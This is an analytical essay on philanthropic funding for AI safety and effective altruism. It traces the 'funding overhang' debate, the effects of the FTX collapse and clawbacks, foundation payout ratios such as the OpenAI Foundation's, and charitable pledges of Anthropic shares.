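When a small donor pays for a project that a large funder would otherwise have supported, the effect depends on what limits the large funder. A funder with a fixed yearly budget will spend the freed money straight away, while one that already funds every good project it has time to assess will leave it invested. In 2021, with giving at about 1% of capital, many large donors were probably closer to the second case, so a small gift might not have paid for any extra work until years later.

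Small donors had a better case for giving when they had knowledge or options that large funders lacked. 80,000 Hours pointed out that Open Philanthropy often couldn't pursue small grants to individuals and didn't cover many promising causes. A donor who knew a capable researcher in need of a few thousand dollars could fund work that no foundation would have noticed.

### The dispute over the term

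Todd soon regretted talking about an overhang. In the October 2021 talk, he said the phrase made funding sound easy to get. By the following summer, with markets falling, people were asking where the overhang had gone. On 10 July, Todd (2022) answered in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* that they should drop the term, because it suggested that there is a correct amount of money and anything above it is useless.

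He proposed talking about the funding bar instead. If the movement ranked every opportunity it will meet over the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and funded them from the top until the money ran out, the bar would be the value per dollar of the last one funded. New donors or rising share prices lower the bar, and discovering better projects raises it. More money always helps, but each extra dollar helps less as the bar falls.

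GiveWell's funding bar is the clearest example. Todd put it at about 10 times the value of cash transfers in 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. For longtermist causes, which are concerned with the long-run future and include AI safety, he could only guess that the bar was perhaps 10 units in 2015, 2 in 2021 and 3 in 2022. He thought a twofold change would rarely alter a decision, given how uncertain everything else was, but a fivefold or tenfold change could.

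If the bar fell from 10 to 2, a longtermist dollar lost 80% of its value. With logarithmic returns, a fivefold increase in expected resources would cause the same drop. Todd had estimated that committed money grew 4.6-fold from 2015 to 2021, while yearly giving grew only 2.6-fold, so his guess about the bar fits committed capital much better than current spending. This is weak support, because Todd made all these estimates himself and the totals cover every cause. Still, the bar implies that unspent money can already make a cause less neglected, because funders who expect more money should accept weaker projects now.

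The fall for global health was much smaller, at 30%, because a new fortune makes little difference to a field that already has plenty of moderately good projects to fund.

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, defended the term on the same day. He described a process that matches a flow of people willing to do projects with a flow of money to pay for them. When the flows are about equal, more of either produces more work. Many academic fields have too many people for the money, so an extra grant creates a job, while an extra applicant mostly displaces someone else. In a funding overhang, an extra capable person can usually find support, while extra money mostly stays unspent for a time or goes elsewhere. It might raise salaries, but it won't create many jobs. Cotton-Barratt thought that direct work on longtermist causes had a funding overhang and would continue to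 have one for some time.

He still thought donations had value. In the comments on Todd's post, he distinguished the value of money for getting more work done immediately from its overall value. He was happy to treat the immediate value as zero for some important work, but he strongly objected to treating the overall value that way. Most extra money would be saved for a year when people were less scarce. A gift to a charity might return another donor's money to the common reserve, which was fine if the small donor trusted whoever controlled the reserve. A donor with local knowledge might also find a project that nobody else would have funded, or save a grantmaker the trouble of investigating a project.

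Todd accepted that "overhang" could describe a sudden increase in money that lowers the bar for funding, or one that makes the skills needed to spend it more valuable. But he preferred to say that a field was less constrained by funding and more constrained by something else.

Another commenter, Matt Boyd, compared the problem to health budgeting, where officials rank treatments by cost-effectiveness and fund them in order until the money runs out. If they reach the end of the list with money left over, there is an overhang. Todd replied that the list never ends, because after funding everything that does 10 units of good per dollar, a donor can fund whatever does 1 unit, then 0.1, and so on. Boyd agreed in theory but said that in practice only a limited number of options have been assessed, so donors can run out of assessed options before they run out of money.

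Both points seem right, but over different periods. Over decades, people can think of more projects and funders can accept less promising ones, so the good done per dollar falls gradually. Within a year, a foundation can choose only among the proposals it has received and had time to assess. Another commenter, Max Clarke, noted that an overhang also depends on how good applicants must be before anyone will hire them. Recruiting more people who fall below that standard doesn't reduce the overhang, but funders could reduce it by lowering that standard, much as they can by accepting less promising projects.

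Vaidehi Agarwalla also criticized 80,000 Hours, commenting that it had repeatedly promoted simple ideas to a wide audience and later told people they had taken them too far, often without acknowledging its own part. She gave earning to give and "talent gaps" as earlier examples. Todd accepted some of the general criticism and edited his post to link to the 2021 article. But he doubted that the word "overhang" had led anyone into the wrong career, and he maintained that the increase in funding had changed the movement's priorities.

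Cotton-Barratt's picture means that a field's neglectedness needs separate scores for money and for people. 80,000 Hours' definition allows this because it is based on the effect of extra dollars or extra people. In 2021, AI safety could have had more money than it could use that year while being badly short of researchers and managers, in which case an extra worker would have been worth much more than the money for an extra salary.

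His picture also shows a limit of the expected-use formula. The formula leaves out pledged money that organisations can't turn into work in time, which makes an extra dollar look more valuable. But if a shortage of people is holding back the pledged money, it will hold back the extra dollar too. A donor can't assume that a new gift will do better than the money already waiting, unless it goes to a team that is ready to hire or pays to train the people organisations lack.

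An overhang can also end while a large reserve of money remains. Cotton-Barratt noted that the holders of a big reserve still have to decide how much to spend this year and how much to keep, so good projects may go unfunded even when billions of dollars are unspent.

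## How falling asset prices and the FTX collapse reversed the count

In July 2021 Todd expected the overhang to last at least five more years, but on 10 July 2022, four months before FTX failed, he wrote that it seemed to have gone away. He explained that rising technology shares and cryptocurrencies had lowered the funding bar, and that a market crash had then raised it a bit. In his 2021 article, 80,000 Hours had called such a crash fairly likely in the short term.

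### The losses before FTX failed

Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in early July, in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets lost almost half their value over all of 2022.

A funder with less money has to raise its bar, but Berger and Favaloro pointed out that this affects some causes much more than others. In their example, a malaria-net charity's first $10m does 1,100 units of good per dollar and its next $10m does 1,000, because it can do similar work in a new place. A charity researching malaria treatments does 2,000 units per dollar with its first $10m but only 500 with the next, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050 units per dollar,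 the net charity loses half its funding and the research charity loses nothing.

Most of GiveWell's charities are scalable. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give them $500m in 2022 but gave $350m, even though GiveWell had found many more good opportunities than expected. In *Organizational Updates* (2022), GiveWell cut the forecast for its total fundraising that year from $700–800m to $500–600m, mainly because technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had fallen. Open Philanthropy's change of plan explains about $150m of that drop, and GiveWell expected its other donors to give less too.

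Berger also thought that announcing the tentative $500m plan had led some donors to hold off, so he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap. Those donors had treated planned money as if it were already available, much as the committed-capital rule does, and $150m of it never came. This happened in global health, but AI safety donors could make the same mistake.

Meanwhile, the grants Open Philanthropy recommended rose from roughly $400m in 2021 to over $650m in 2022. A donor who looked only at current spending would have thought its causes were becoming less neglected, even though the money available to fund them was shrinking. Open Philanthropy had aimed to triple its 2021 giving by 2025, to about $1.2bn a year. Berger's review of 2022 dropped that goal and set no other for 2024 or 2025.

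### The end of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's fortune still looked intact in mid-2022. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, estimates that the effective altruism movement's money peaked at close to $50bn.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, when the fund had been operating for less than nine months.

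Sources disagree about how much the Future Fund gave away in that time. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* puts its awards at about $150–200m. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), the fund's own last detailed account, lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132m, with another $25m likely soon. Sempere cites a Forbes figure of $160m by September. But ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) counts the $160m as the staff's commitments alone and adds $50m from regrantors, people outside the fund with their own grant budgets.

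The lower total fits the June account better, since $132m plus $25m is $157m. The higher total would mean the fund committed nearly $80m more in just over two months. Either way, the forum commenter's range looks about right for awards. The fund paid out less than it awarded because it failed before it could honour all its commitments.

Even $210m is 1.3% of the $16.5bn that Todd had credited to FTX's founders. AI received $20m of the June total, or about 0.1% of the $16.5bn. The comparison is a little unfair, because Todd was counting money to be given away over decades and the fund had just started.

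The fund committed $132m in its first four months, a rate of about $400m a year, roughly what the whole movement gave annually before FTX's founders became large donors. It did this partly by giving more than 100 regrantors their own budgets and usually approving their choices within 72 hours. The shortage of people able to make grants, one reason for the overhang, was therefore easing when the money disappeared.

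### Money that charities had to return

US bankruptcy law lets the estate of a failed company claw back money that the company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. Gifts to charity are obvious candidates, and the Future Fund made all its grants within that period.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain that then housed 80,000 Hours and other projects, repaid everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* gives the total as $26,786,503. Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement of more than $22.5m with the American charity. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to a UK Charity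 Commission statement quoted in *habryka's quick takes*. Together, these two amounts match the total Effective Ventures announced.

This settlement alone equals between an eighth and a fifth of what the Future Fund awarded. How much other recipients repaid is less clear. The forum commenter who estimated the fund's awards says BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, returned money voluntarily. The commenter also says several of the larger recipients were bioscience firms with no clear connection to effective altruism.

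Another commenter in the same discussion thought things might have gone quite differently if people had saved much of the FTX money. But money a charity hasn't spent is the easiest to claw back, so saving it would have given little protection. Clawbacks can also make records of past spending wrong, since a grant that a charity later repays was in effect a loan.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and higher bar

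Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist areas, which were AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, said it would have to raise its bar for grants because FTX's former grantees would need other funders, its own capital had fallen, and the longtermist community was growing. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and still make some urgent grants.

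In the comments, people disagreed about how much of the gap it should fill. One thought it should increase longtermist spending significantly for a year or so. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was worth funding, and suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. A third argued that extra money should now do an unusual amount of good, since the FTX money had gone but the people and project ideas were all still there.

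The third commenter also argued that a funder that can predict its bar will fall should lower it now, since otherwise it will reject projects that are better than ones it will fund later. So the bar should mostly move when something unexpected happens. On this view, funders were right to lower their bar while they reasonably expected FTX's money, and to raise it when that money vanished.

The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how Open Philanthropy set its new bar:

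1. Its team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the past 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They split some large grants into slices, because the first $1m given to a project may be worth much more than the next.
2. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital annually uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50.
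3. They sorted the grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable budget with room to grow. They would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grant money from those 18 months went to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would pass the new bar, though he stressed that failing it did not make a grant bad.

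He called the exercise very messy, and they set the cut-off partly by intuition. Where they drew the line mattered a lot, because 30% of the money had gone to tier 5. The result also doesn't measure how far the bar had moved in good done per dollar. But it is better evidence than Todd's guesses about the longtermist bar, because it comes from comparing actual grants.

Karnofsky still expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because so many good projects now had no other funder. An extra dollar had become more valuable, but a neglectedness score based on that spending would not have reflected this change.

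### Funding from 2023 to 2025

Tan's *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024) measured spending on effective altruism's infrastructure, such as community building, training, fundraising and research into which causes to support. This spending rose from $109m in 2021 to $193m in 2022, then fell to $117m in 2023. Longtermist work received $274m of the three-year total, or about two-thirds. The changes came largely from Open Philanthropy, whose grants for building up work on global catastrophic risks tripled in 2022 and then fell to twice their 2021 level.

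The report comes from CEARCH, a group that researches which causes to prioritise. CEARCH left out FTX's money, reasoning that the clawbacks had made it more like loans. The omission makes the boom and the fall look smaller than they seemed at the time. By June 2022 the Future Fund had committed $34m to effective altruism itself. Adding that to the 2022 total for infrastructure spending would make the fall in 2023 about 48% instead of 39%, although the two sources may not define the category in the same way. Either way, infrastructure spending in 2023 was still slightly above its 2021 level.

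AI safety funding has no comparable yearly series. 80,000 Hours estimated $40m for 2019, and Coefficient Giving's totals are $168m for 2024 and $351m for 2025. These figures use different definitions, but they suggest that within about two years of the collapse, funding was well above its level before FTX. They don't show whether funding dipped in 2023.

Smaller funds ran short. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* puts the monthly funding gap at about $450,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $550,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. The summary is machine-written, so these figures are only a rough guide. The two gaps total about $12m a year, under 2% of what Open Philanthropy expected to give in 2023. The Infrastructure Fund's shortage did not last. Around the start of 2025, EA Forum's *Grantmaking* page listed a post titled "EAIF isn't *currently*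 funding constrained".

High rejection rates are weaker evidence of a shortage. Joey, Skoglund and Lundin (2024) reported in *Meta Charity Funders* that their circle of donors had funded 11 of 109 applications. But the Future Fund's open call accepted an even smaller share in early 2022, when money was most abundant.

Uncertainty about funding was a problem in itself. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, who was involved with the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, wrote that Open Philanthropy's bar for longtermist funding was hard to judge from outside. The commenter said this could make the incubator more hesitant to start organisations that would depend on Open Philanthropy, and that it also put off potential founders. Another commenter asked whether existing projects would lose their funding. Karnofsky replied that he expected more discontinued grants than usual, but that Open Philanthropy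 generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

### Donors whose fortunes fall together

Todd reached his $46bn total by adding up the donors' fortunes, without adjusting for the chance that they would all fall at once. In the same 80,000 Hours article, he warned that the movement's money was heavily tilted towards Facebook and FTX, and that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were probably about five times as volatile as Facebook shares. He used this only to advise smaller donors to own other kinds of assets.

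Halving the Moskovitz row in Todd's table and removing FTX cuts the total from $46bn to roughly $18bn, a fall of about 60%. If FTX had survived but lost 80% of its value, as 80,000 Hours said could easily happen, the total would still have fallen to about $22bn, or by 53%. An ordinary crash could therefore have caused most of the fall even without the bankruptcy.

Shared risk can also raise the value of a dollar today. Suppose a field has two donors, each equally likely to end up with $10bn or $2bn to give. The expected total is $12bn whether or not their fortunes move together. If returns are logarithmic and the two fortunes are independent, a dollar is worth 40% more than it would be if $12bn were certain. If the fortunes rise and fall together, it is worth 80% more, because the field is twice as likely to end up with only $4bn.

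This gives an advantage to donors whose wealth comes from somewhere else, since they can still give when the large donors have lost money. In the comments on Todd's July 2022 post, Cotton-Barratt offered a rough value for longtermist donations and said it should be lower for money correlated with the movement's other funding.

### People hired with money that might not come

Many Future Fund grants paid for people's time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was to receive $1.2m to hire several key staff. The Federation of American Scientists was to receive $1m for a researcher and an assistant to work on immigration and AI policy for three years. Regrantors also made more than 30 grants for training and career changes. One went to a recent law graduate who had a pending offer from a law firm but chose biosecurity policy work after the fund approved his grant within 24 hours.

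It is unclear how many of these recipients lost money. But if a donor promises three years of salary and collapses after nine months, the organisation can be worse off than if it had received no offer, because by then it has hired someone and may have stopped looking for other funders. Open Philanthropy set up a programme for affected Future Fund grantees, which would have reduced the harm for some of them.

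A failed pledge can reduce the useful work a field does, but the expected-use formula counts it as adding nothing. The risk is greatest when organisations expand before the money arrives, which they must do to spend a large pledge quickly.

### The Anthropic shares

Donors can also lose control of assets that are rising in value. Sempere notes that Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580m funding round for Anthropic. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, says the FTX estate sold its roughly 8% stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884m, though this figure may not cover the whole stake.

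In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965bn. An 8% stake would be worth $77bn at that price, but the company had issued new shares since the sale. Its two funding rounds in 2026 would have reduced the stake to about 6.9%, worth $66bn, and earlier share issues would have reduced it further. Even if the stake were worth half that, it would be twice the amount Todd had credited to FTX's founders in 2021.

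None of this value was available for charity after the bankruptcy, because the estate had to use its assets to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. In the formula, the value of the asset (A) rose while the chance that its owner would give it away (p) fell to zero. A donor who had discounted FTX's promises only for the risk of a falling share price would not have accounted for the fall in p, and neither would anyone who now discounts pledges of Anthropic shares in the same way.

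## Foundations that hold more than they spend

Money that a foundation already owns doesn't depend on a donor keeping a promise, so p in the expected-use formula is close to one. We still don't know how much the foundation will spend in time (w) or how much of that will go to AI safety (s). The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme case. It held about $167bn at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41m that year, or 0.025% of its assets.

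### Why foundations hold money back

A foundation can always give away more by accepting weaker projects, but it has a reason to wait if it expects a later grant to do more good. Suppose the best project it has turned down would do 10 units of good per dollar. If it invests the dollar instead and earns 5% a year after inflation, it will have $1.63 in ten years. If the projects available then do 7 units per dollar, waiting does 11.4 units of good, and the foundation was right to turn the first project down. If other donors have already funded those projects and the best one left does only 5 units per dollar, waiting does 8.1 units, and the foundation should have funded the first project. A foundation's funding bar therefore depends partly on how much it expects other donors to give.

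In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175m to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), mainly because it now expected much more money later, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It also halved its bar for global health. A dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, down from about $2,000. In health terms, Coefficient will pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life.

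If returns are logarithmic, a funder that expects total spending to double should halve its bar. Most of the expected money had not arrived, and Coefficient Giving said it quite possibly never would, because much of it depends on extremely volatile assets. It described the $1bn as a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving, a major funder, was therefore using something close to the expected-use rule, with its own guess about p.

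More assets don't always lower a funder's bar for grants by much. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported in December that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, yet the global health bar had fallen only from about 2,100 to 2,000. Coefficient Giving's staff had kept finding better projects, which used up much of the extra money at nearly the old standard.

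Foundations also wait for evidence, and sometimes regret it. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more research. Lead does irreversible harm to children's brains, so later grants can't undo the harm done during the delay.

The last reason is a shortage of staff, which can leave money unspent even when possible grants are well above a funder's bar. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that many of its best grants were far above the bar but could only happen after its staff recruited a founder or helped set up an organisation. Such projects don't appear in lists of unfunded applications. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026.

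### Who has to pay out 5%

US law restricts lobbying by private foundations and imposes an excise tax on those that don't distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year.

The payout rule is looser than it sounds. *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, describes the Musk Foundation's tax return for 2025. The foundation had about $16bn and gave away almost $400m, or 2.5%. This may have been legal, because a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year. More than $310m of what it gave went to another nonprofit that Elon Musk founded, which runs a school in Texas, and $20m went into a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing it on.

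The rule applies to Good Ventures because it is a private foundation, but it covers only what the foundation already owns, not the couple's personal fortune. In late 2022 Moskovitz put the foundation's assets at about $3bn. The rule would have required only about $150m of grants in a year when Open Philanthropy recommended over $650m.

The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum payout because it is not a private foundation. The same is true of the Future of Life Institute, which is a public charity, and Jaan Tallinn, who gives as an individual. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic is setting up its own charitable fund as a limited liability company, which also has no required payout and doesn't have to file public tax returns.

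### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient has directed more than $8bn since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. It directed more than $1bn of that in 2025, when donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200m. That year it committed $351m, about a third of the total, to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its technical safety team increased its grantmaking from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

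Outsiders can estimate whether Good Ventures' payout ratio is rising or falling, but they can't calculate it with any confidence because Coefficient reports changes in Good Ventures' available assets but not their total. Coefficient's total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, while the part from other donors more than doubled. That implies that Good Ventures' part grew by roughly 40% that year, while its assets took about two years to grow by 50%. Unless most of the asset growth came in 2025, Good Ventures was paying out a larger share of its assets than before.

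The ratio has probably risen again. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected its $175m for GiveWell's recommendations to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, which implies a planned total of about $1.6bn. Adding the July increase of $825m brings that to about $2.4bn. If AI work receives just over $1bn, as Coefficient projects, its share will be a little above 40%. This figure is rough because other budgets may also have changed.

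Berger said in late July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster. But nobody could have predicted its AI spending from its assets even a few months ahead. His March letter warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers might spend their time helping to create organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. But by the end of August, Coefficient was on track to nearly triple its AI giving.

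Quicker decisions and bigger grants account for much of the change. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10m for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It also gave $160m to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than Coefficient's technical safety team gave to all its grantees in 2025. A foundation short of staff can therefore still raise its spending quickly by entrusting very large sums to a few organisations. Coefficient nevertheless says a lack of staff time is the main thing holding it back.

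The same shortage pushes Coefficient's money towards causes that need less staff time. Coefficient could add $825m through GiveWell with little extra administration, because GiveWell chooses the grants and many of them pay for health programmes that can expand into new regions. Coefficient has no equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety. So when a foundation with several causes increases its spending, AI safety may get a smaller share of the increase than the foundation's priorities would suggest.

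Some of the money behind Coefficient's forecast already belongs to a nonprofit. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. They have not named the nonprofit, so a calculation of assets can't include the stake.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake then worth about $130bn. A later tax filing, obtained by the New York Times, values the foundation's equity at $140.2bn at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8bn (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation had started 2025 with about $14m.

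The foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth more now. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports the company's valuation in November. If OpenAI's sale of $122bn of new shares in March diluted the foundation like any other shareholder, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. That would be worth at most $275bn at the November valuation, excluding the rights to further shares, rather than the $325bn that 26% would give. Chuzeville's figure of $221.5bn for the foundation is exactly 26% of the March valuation of $852bn, so it seems to ignore the dilution. Correcting for it would give about $190bn.

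Very little of this is cash. OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing, so the foundation can't sell shares on an exchange to pay for grants, the way a foundation with an ordinary portfolio could.

The OpenAI Foundation gave very little before 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI’s Foundation To Donate $40.5 Million In Grants to US Nonprofits* puts its 2024 total at $7.5m. The $40.5m announced in late 2025 went to 208 community organisations for purposes such as AI literacy, job training and mental health support for veterans. None of those purposes is AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophic harm.

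In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1bn over the following year. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, listed four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community work. The foundation seems to have met its target early. By the start of December it had approved $1bn of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

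The foundation's announcements account for only $280m of that $1bn. It announced $100m for life sciences in April, and in June it said it was finalising $130m of AI resilience grants. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) added $50m for 163 local nonprofits.

AI resilience is also much broader than AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four initial areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety, which covers independent testing and research on keeping AI systems under human control, clearly counts as AI safety. Some of the work on pandemics and cybersecurity might count too, if it guards against catastrophic misuse of AI. Work on how chatbots affect children's learning mostly doesn't.

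If the foundation divided the $130m equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $33m, or 3% of the $1bn. Manifund counts $250m of AI safety spending by the foundation in 2026, which would be 25%. The true share could be anywhere in that range, and the foundation could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a full list of grants.

Its $25bn commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience has the same problem on a larger scale. The foundation has given no deadline and no split between the two causes. When it made the commitment, it was also unclear whether the money would go to outside organisations or the foundation's own projects.

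### The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn

The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from technology, mainly AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins worth about $665m at market prices. Shiba Inu is a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, and its market is thin, so a holder who sells a large block usually gets less than the quoted price.

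If the institute had raised the full amount and spread it evenly over twenty years, it would have about $33m a year to spend, less than 2% of the field's 2026 total. But nearly all of it could go to AI safety, so the institute's s is far higher than the OpenAI Foundation's. The institute also pays for its own campaigns and policy staff, so counting only its grants to others would understate its spending on the field.

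Tallinn, who helped to found the institute, has no endowment of comparable size that outsiders can measure. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He promised to fund grants in 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Nobody could know this minimum until the year ended. It came to about $42m, and he funded about $51m.

Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so his past giving is a poor guide to what he could give if those shares become easy to sell.

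### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, launched Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500m over five years. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists its five priorities as democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. The funders want to protect workers and artists as AI spreads, and to keep a few companies from controlling decisions about the technology.

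Most of this isn't AI safety as donors in the field use the term. It is worth counting only if it would pay for work that an AI safety donor might otherwise have to fund. A grant to protect illustrators' copyright doesn't lower the value of another dollar for research on controlling AI systems. But a grant to a group that wants outside auditors to inspect AI companies might reduce the need for AI safety funding, since a law requiring those inspections could protect both workers from biased hiring software and the public from a dangerous model. The overlap is therefore likely to be larger in policy work than in technical research.

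Whether we count all of Humanity AI's money or only its security priority makes little difference to the field's total. All of it, an average of $100m a year, would add about 5% to Manifund's figure for 2026. The security priority alone would add about 1% if it gets a fifth of the money.

Many of the members are private foundations that have to pay out about 5% a year anyway. Their pledge may shift money from other causes to AI without increasing what they give overall.

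### Reading the payout ratios

| Funder | Assets | Giving | Payout | AI safety's share of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $167bn | $41m | 0.025% | Little or none |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Up to $275bn | $1bn approved in eight months | About 0.4% | Perhaps 3–25% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Total not published | Over $1bn | Unknown | About a third |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | No endowment to measure | $35m | Unknown | 86% |
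| Humanity AI | A $500m pledge | $100m a year on average | 20% of the pledge | A fifth or less, if only security counts |

The 20% for Humanity AI is measured against its $500m pledge, and a five-year pledge averages 20% a year by definition. A fair comparison would use the members' endowments, which are far larger. The OpenAI Foundation's ratio also depends on the denominator. Its $1bn of approvals is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025 but only about 0.4% of the November estimate, and the difference comes entirely from the share price. The 2025 ratio is also unfair to the foundation, which received its stake in October and had barely begun to hire.

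A low ratio shows how much a foundation could increase its spending without new donors. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of $167bn, it would give about $8.4bn a year, more than four times what the whole AI safety field receives. But the ratio doesn't show when that might happen or which causes would benefit. The foundation went from $41m of grants to $1bn of approvals in a year, and all $8.4bn could go to Alzheimer's research.

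The expected-use formula gives a better idea of what is at stake. Manifund's 2026 total without the OpenAI Foundation is $1.6bn, so the rest of the field would spend $8bn over five years at that rate. At the pace of its first eight months of large grants, the foundation would approve $7.5bn in the same period. Suppose organisations turn all the AI safety money into work in time:

| Assumption about the OpenAI Foundation | Added to AI safety over five years | Fall in the value of a dollar |
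|---|---|---|
| Current pace, 3% to AI safety | About $0.2bn | 3% |
| Current pace, 25% to AI safety | $1.9bn | 19% |
| 5% payout, 25% to AI safety | $10.4bn | 57% |
| All assets counted as AI safety money | $167bn | 95% |

A donor who treats the foundation's whole endowment as committed to AI safety would arrive at the last row, but nothing the foundation has announced supports doing so. The first two rows may be too low, because the foundation began making large grants only this year and will probably speed up. The third row would require the foundation's board to decide to give more than five times as fast, which no law obliges it to do.

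## Pledged Anthropic equity, from promise to grant

The OpenAI Foundation owns its shares, but most of the Anthropic stock that people expect to fund charity still belongs to the company or to the founders and employees who promised it. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that as much as $156bn could go to charity as a result. That is about a quarter of what Americans gave to all causes in 2025. The estimate excludes the founders' pledges, which are worth more than $100bn.

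### Following one employee's shares

Suppose an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 pledges 100,000 shares to charity, worth $8.3m at the listing price. This is close to the average pledge. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and Faisal says about half of them take part in its donation-matching programme, so TechCrunch's estimate of total pledges comes to roughly 90,000 shares per participant.

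No charity has received anything at this stage. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* notes that the total will depend on whether employees keep their commitments. The engineer may already benefit from the pledge, though. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic gives employees special shares, which carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits, almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity.

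The engineer's commitment becomes irrevocable when the shares move into a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with several fund providers, including Daffy. Anthropic then matches the gift. For longer-serving employees, it adds three shares for every share donated, which comes to 300,000 for the engineer. The match is one to one for employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). The matching shares are Class N stock, which has no voting rights but converts to ordinary stock when the holder sells it.

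The match depends entirely on the gift. If the engineer gives only half of what she pledged, charity loses 50,000 of her shares and 150,000 of the company's. A donor who thinks there is a 70% chance that employees will keep their pledges should therefore apply the same 70% to the match.

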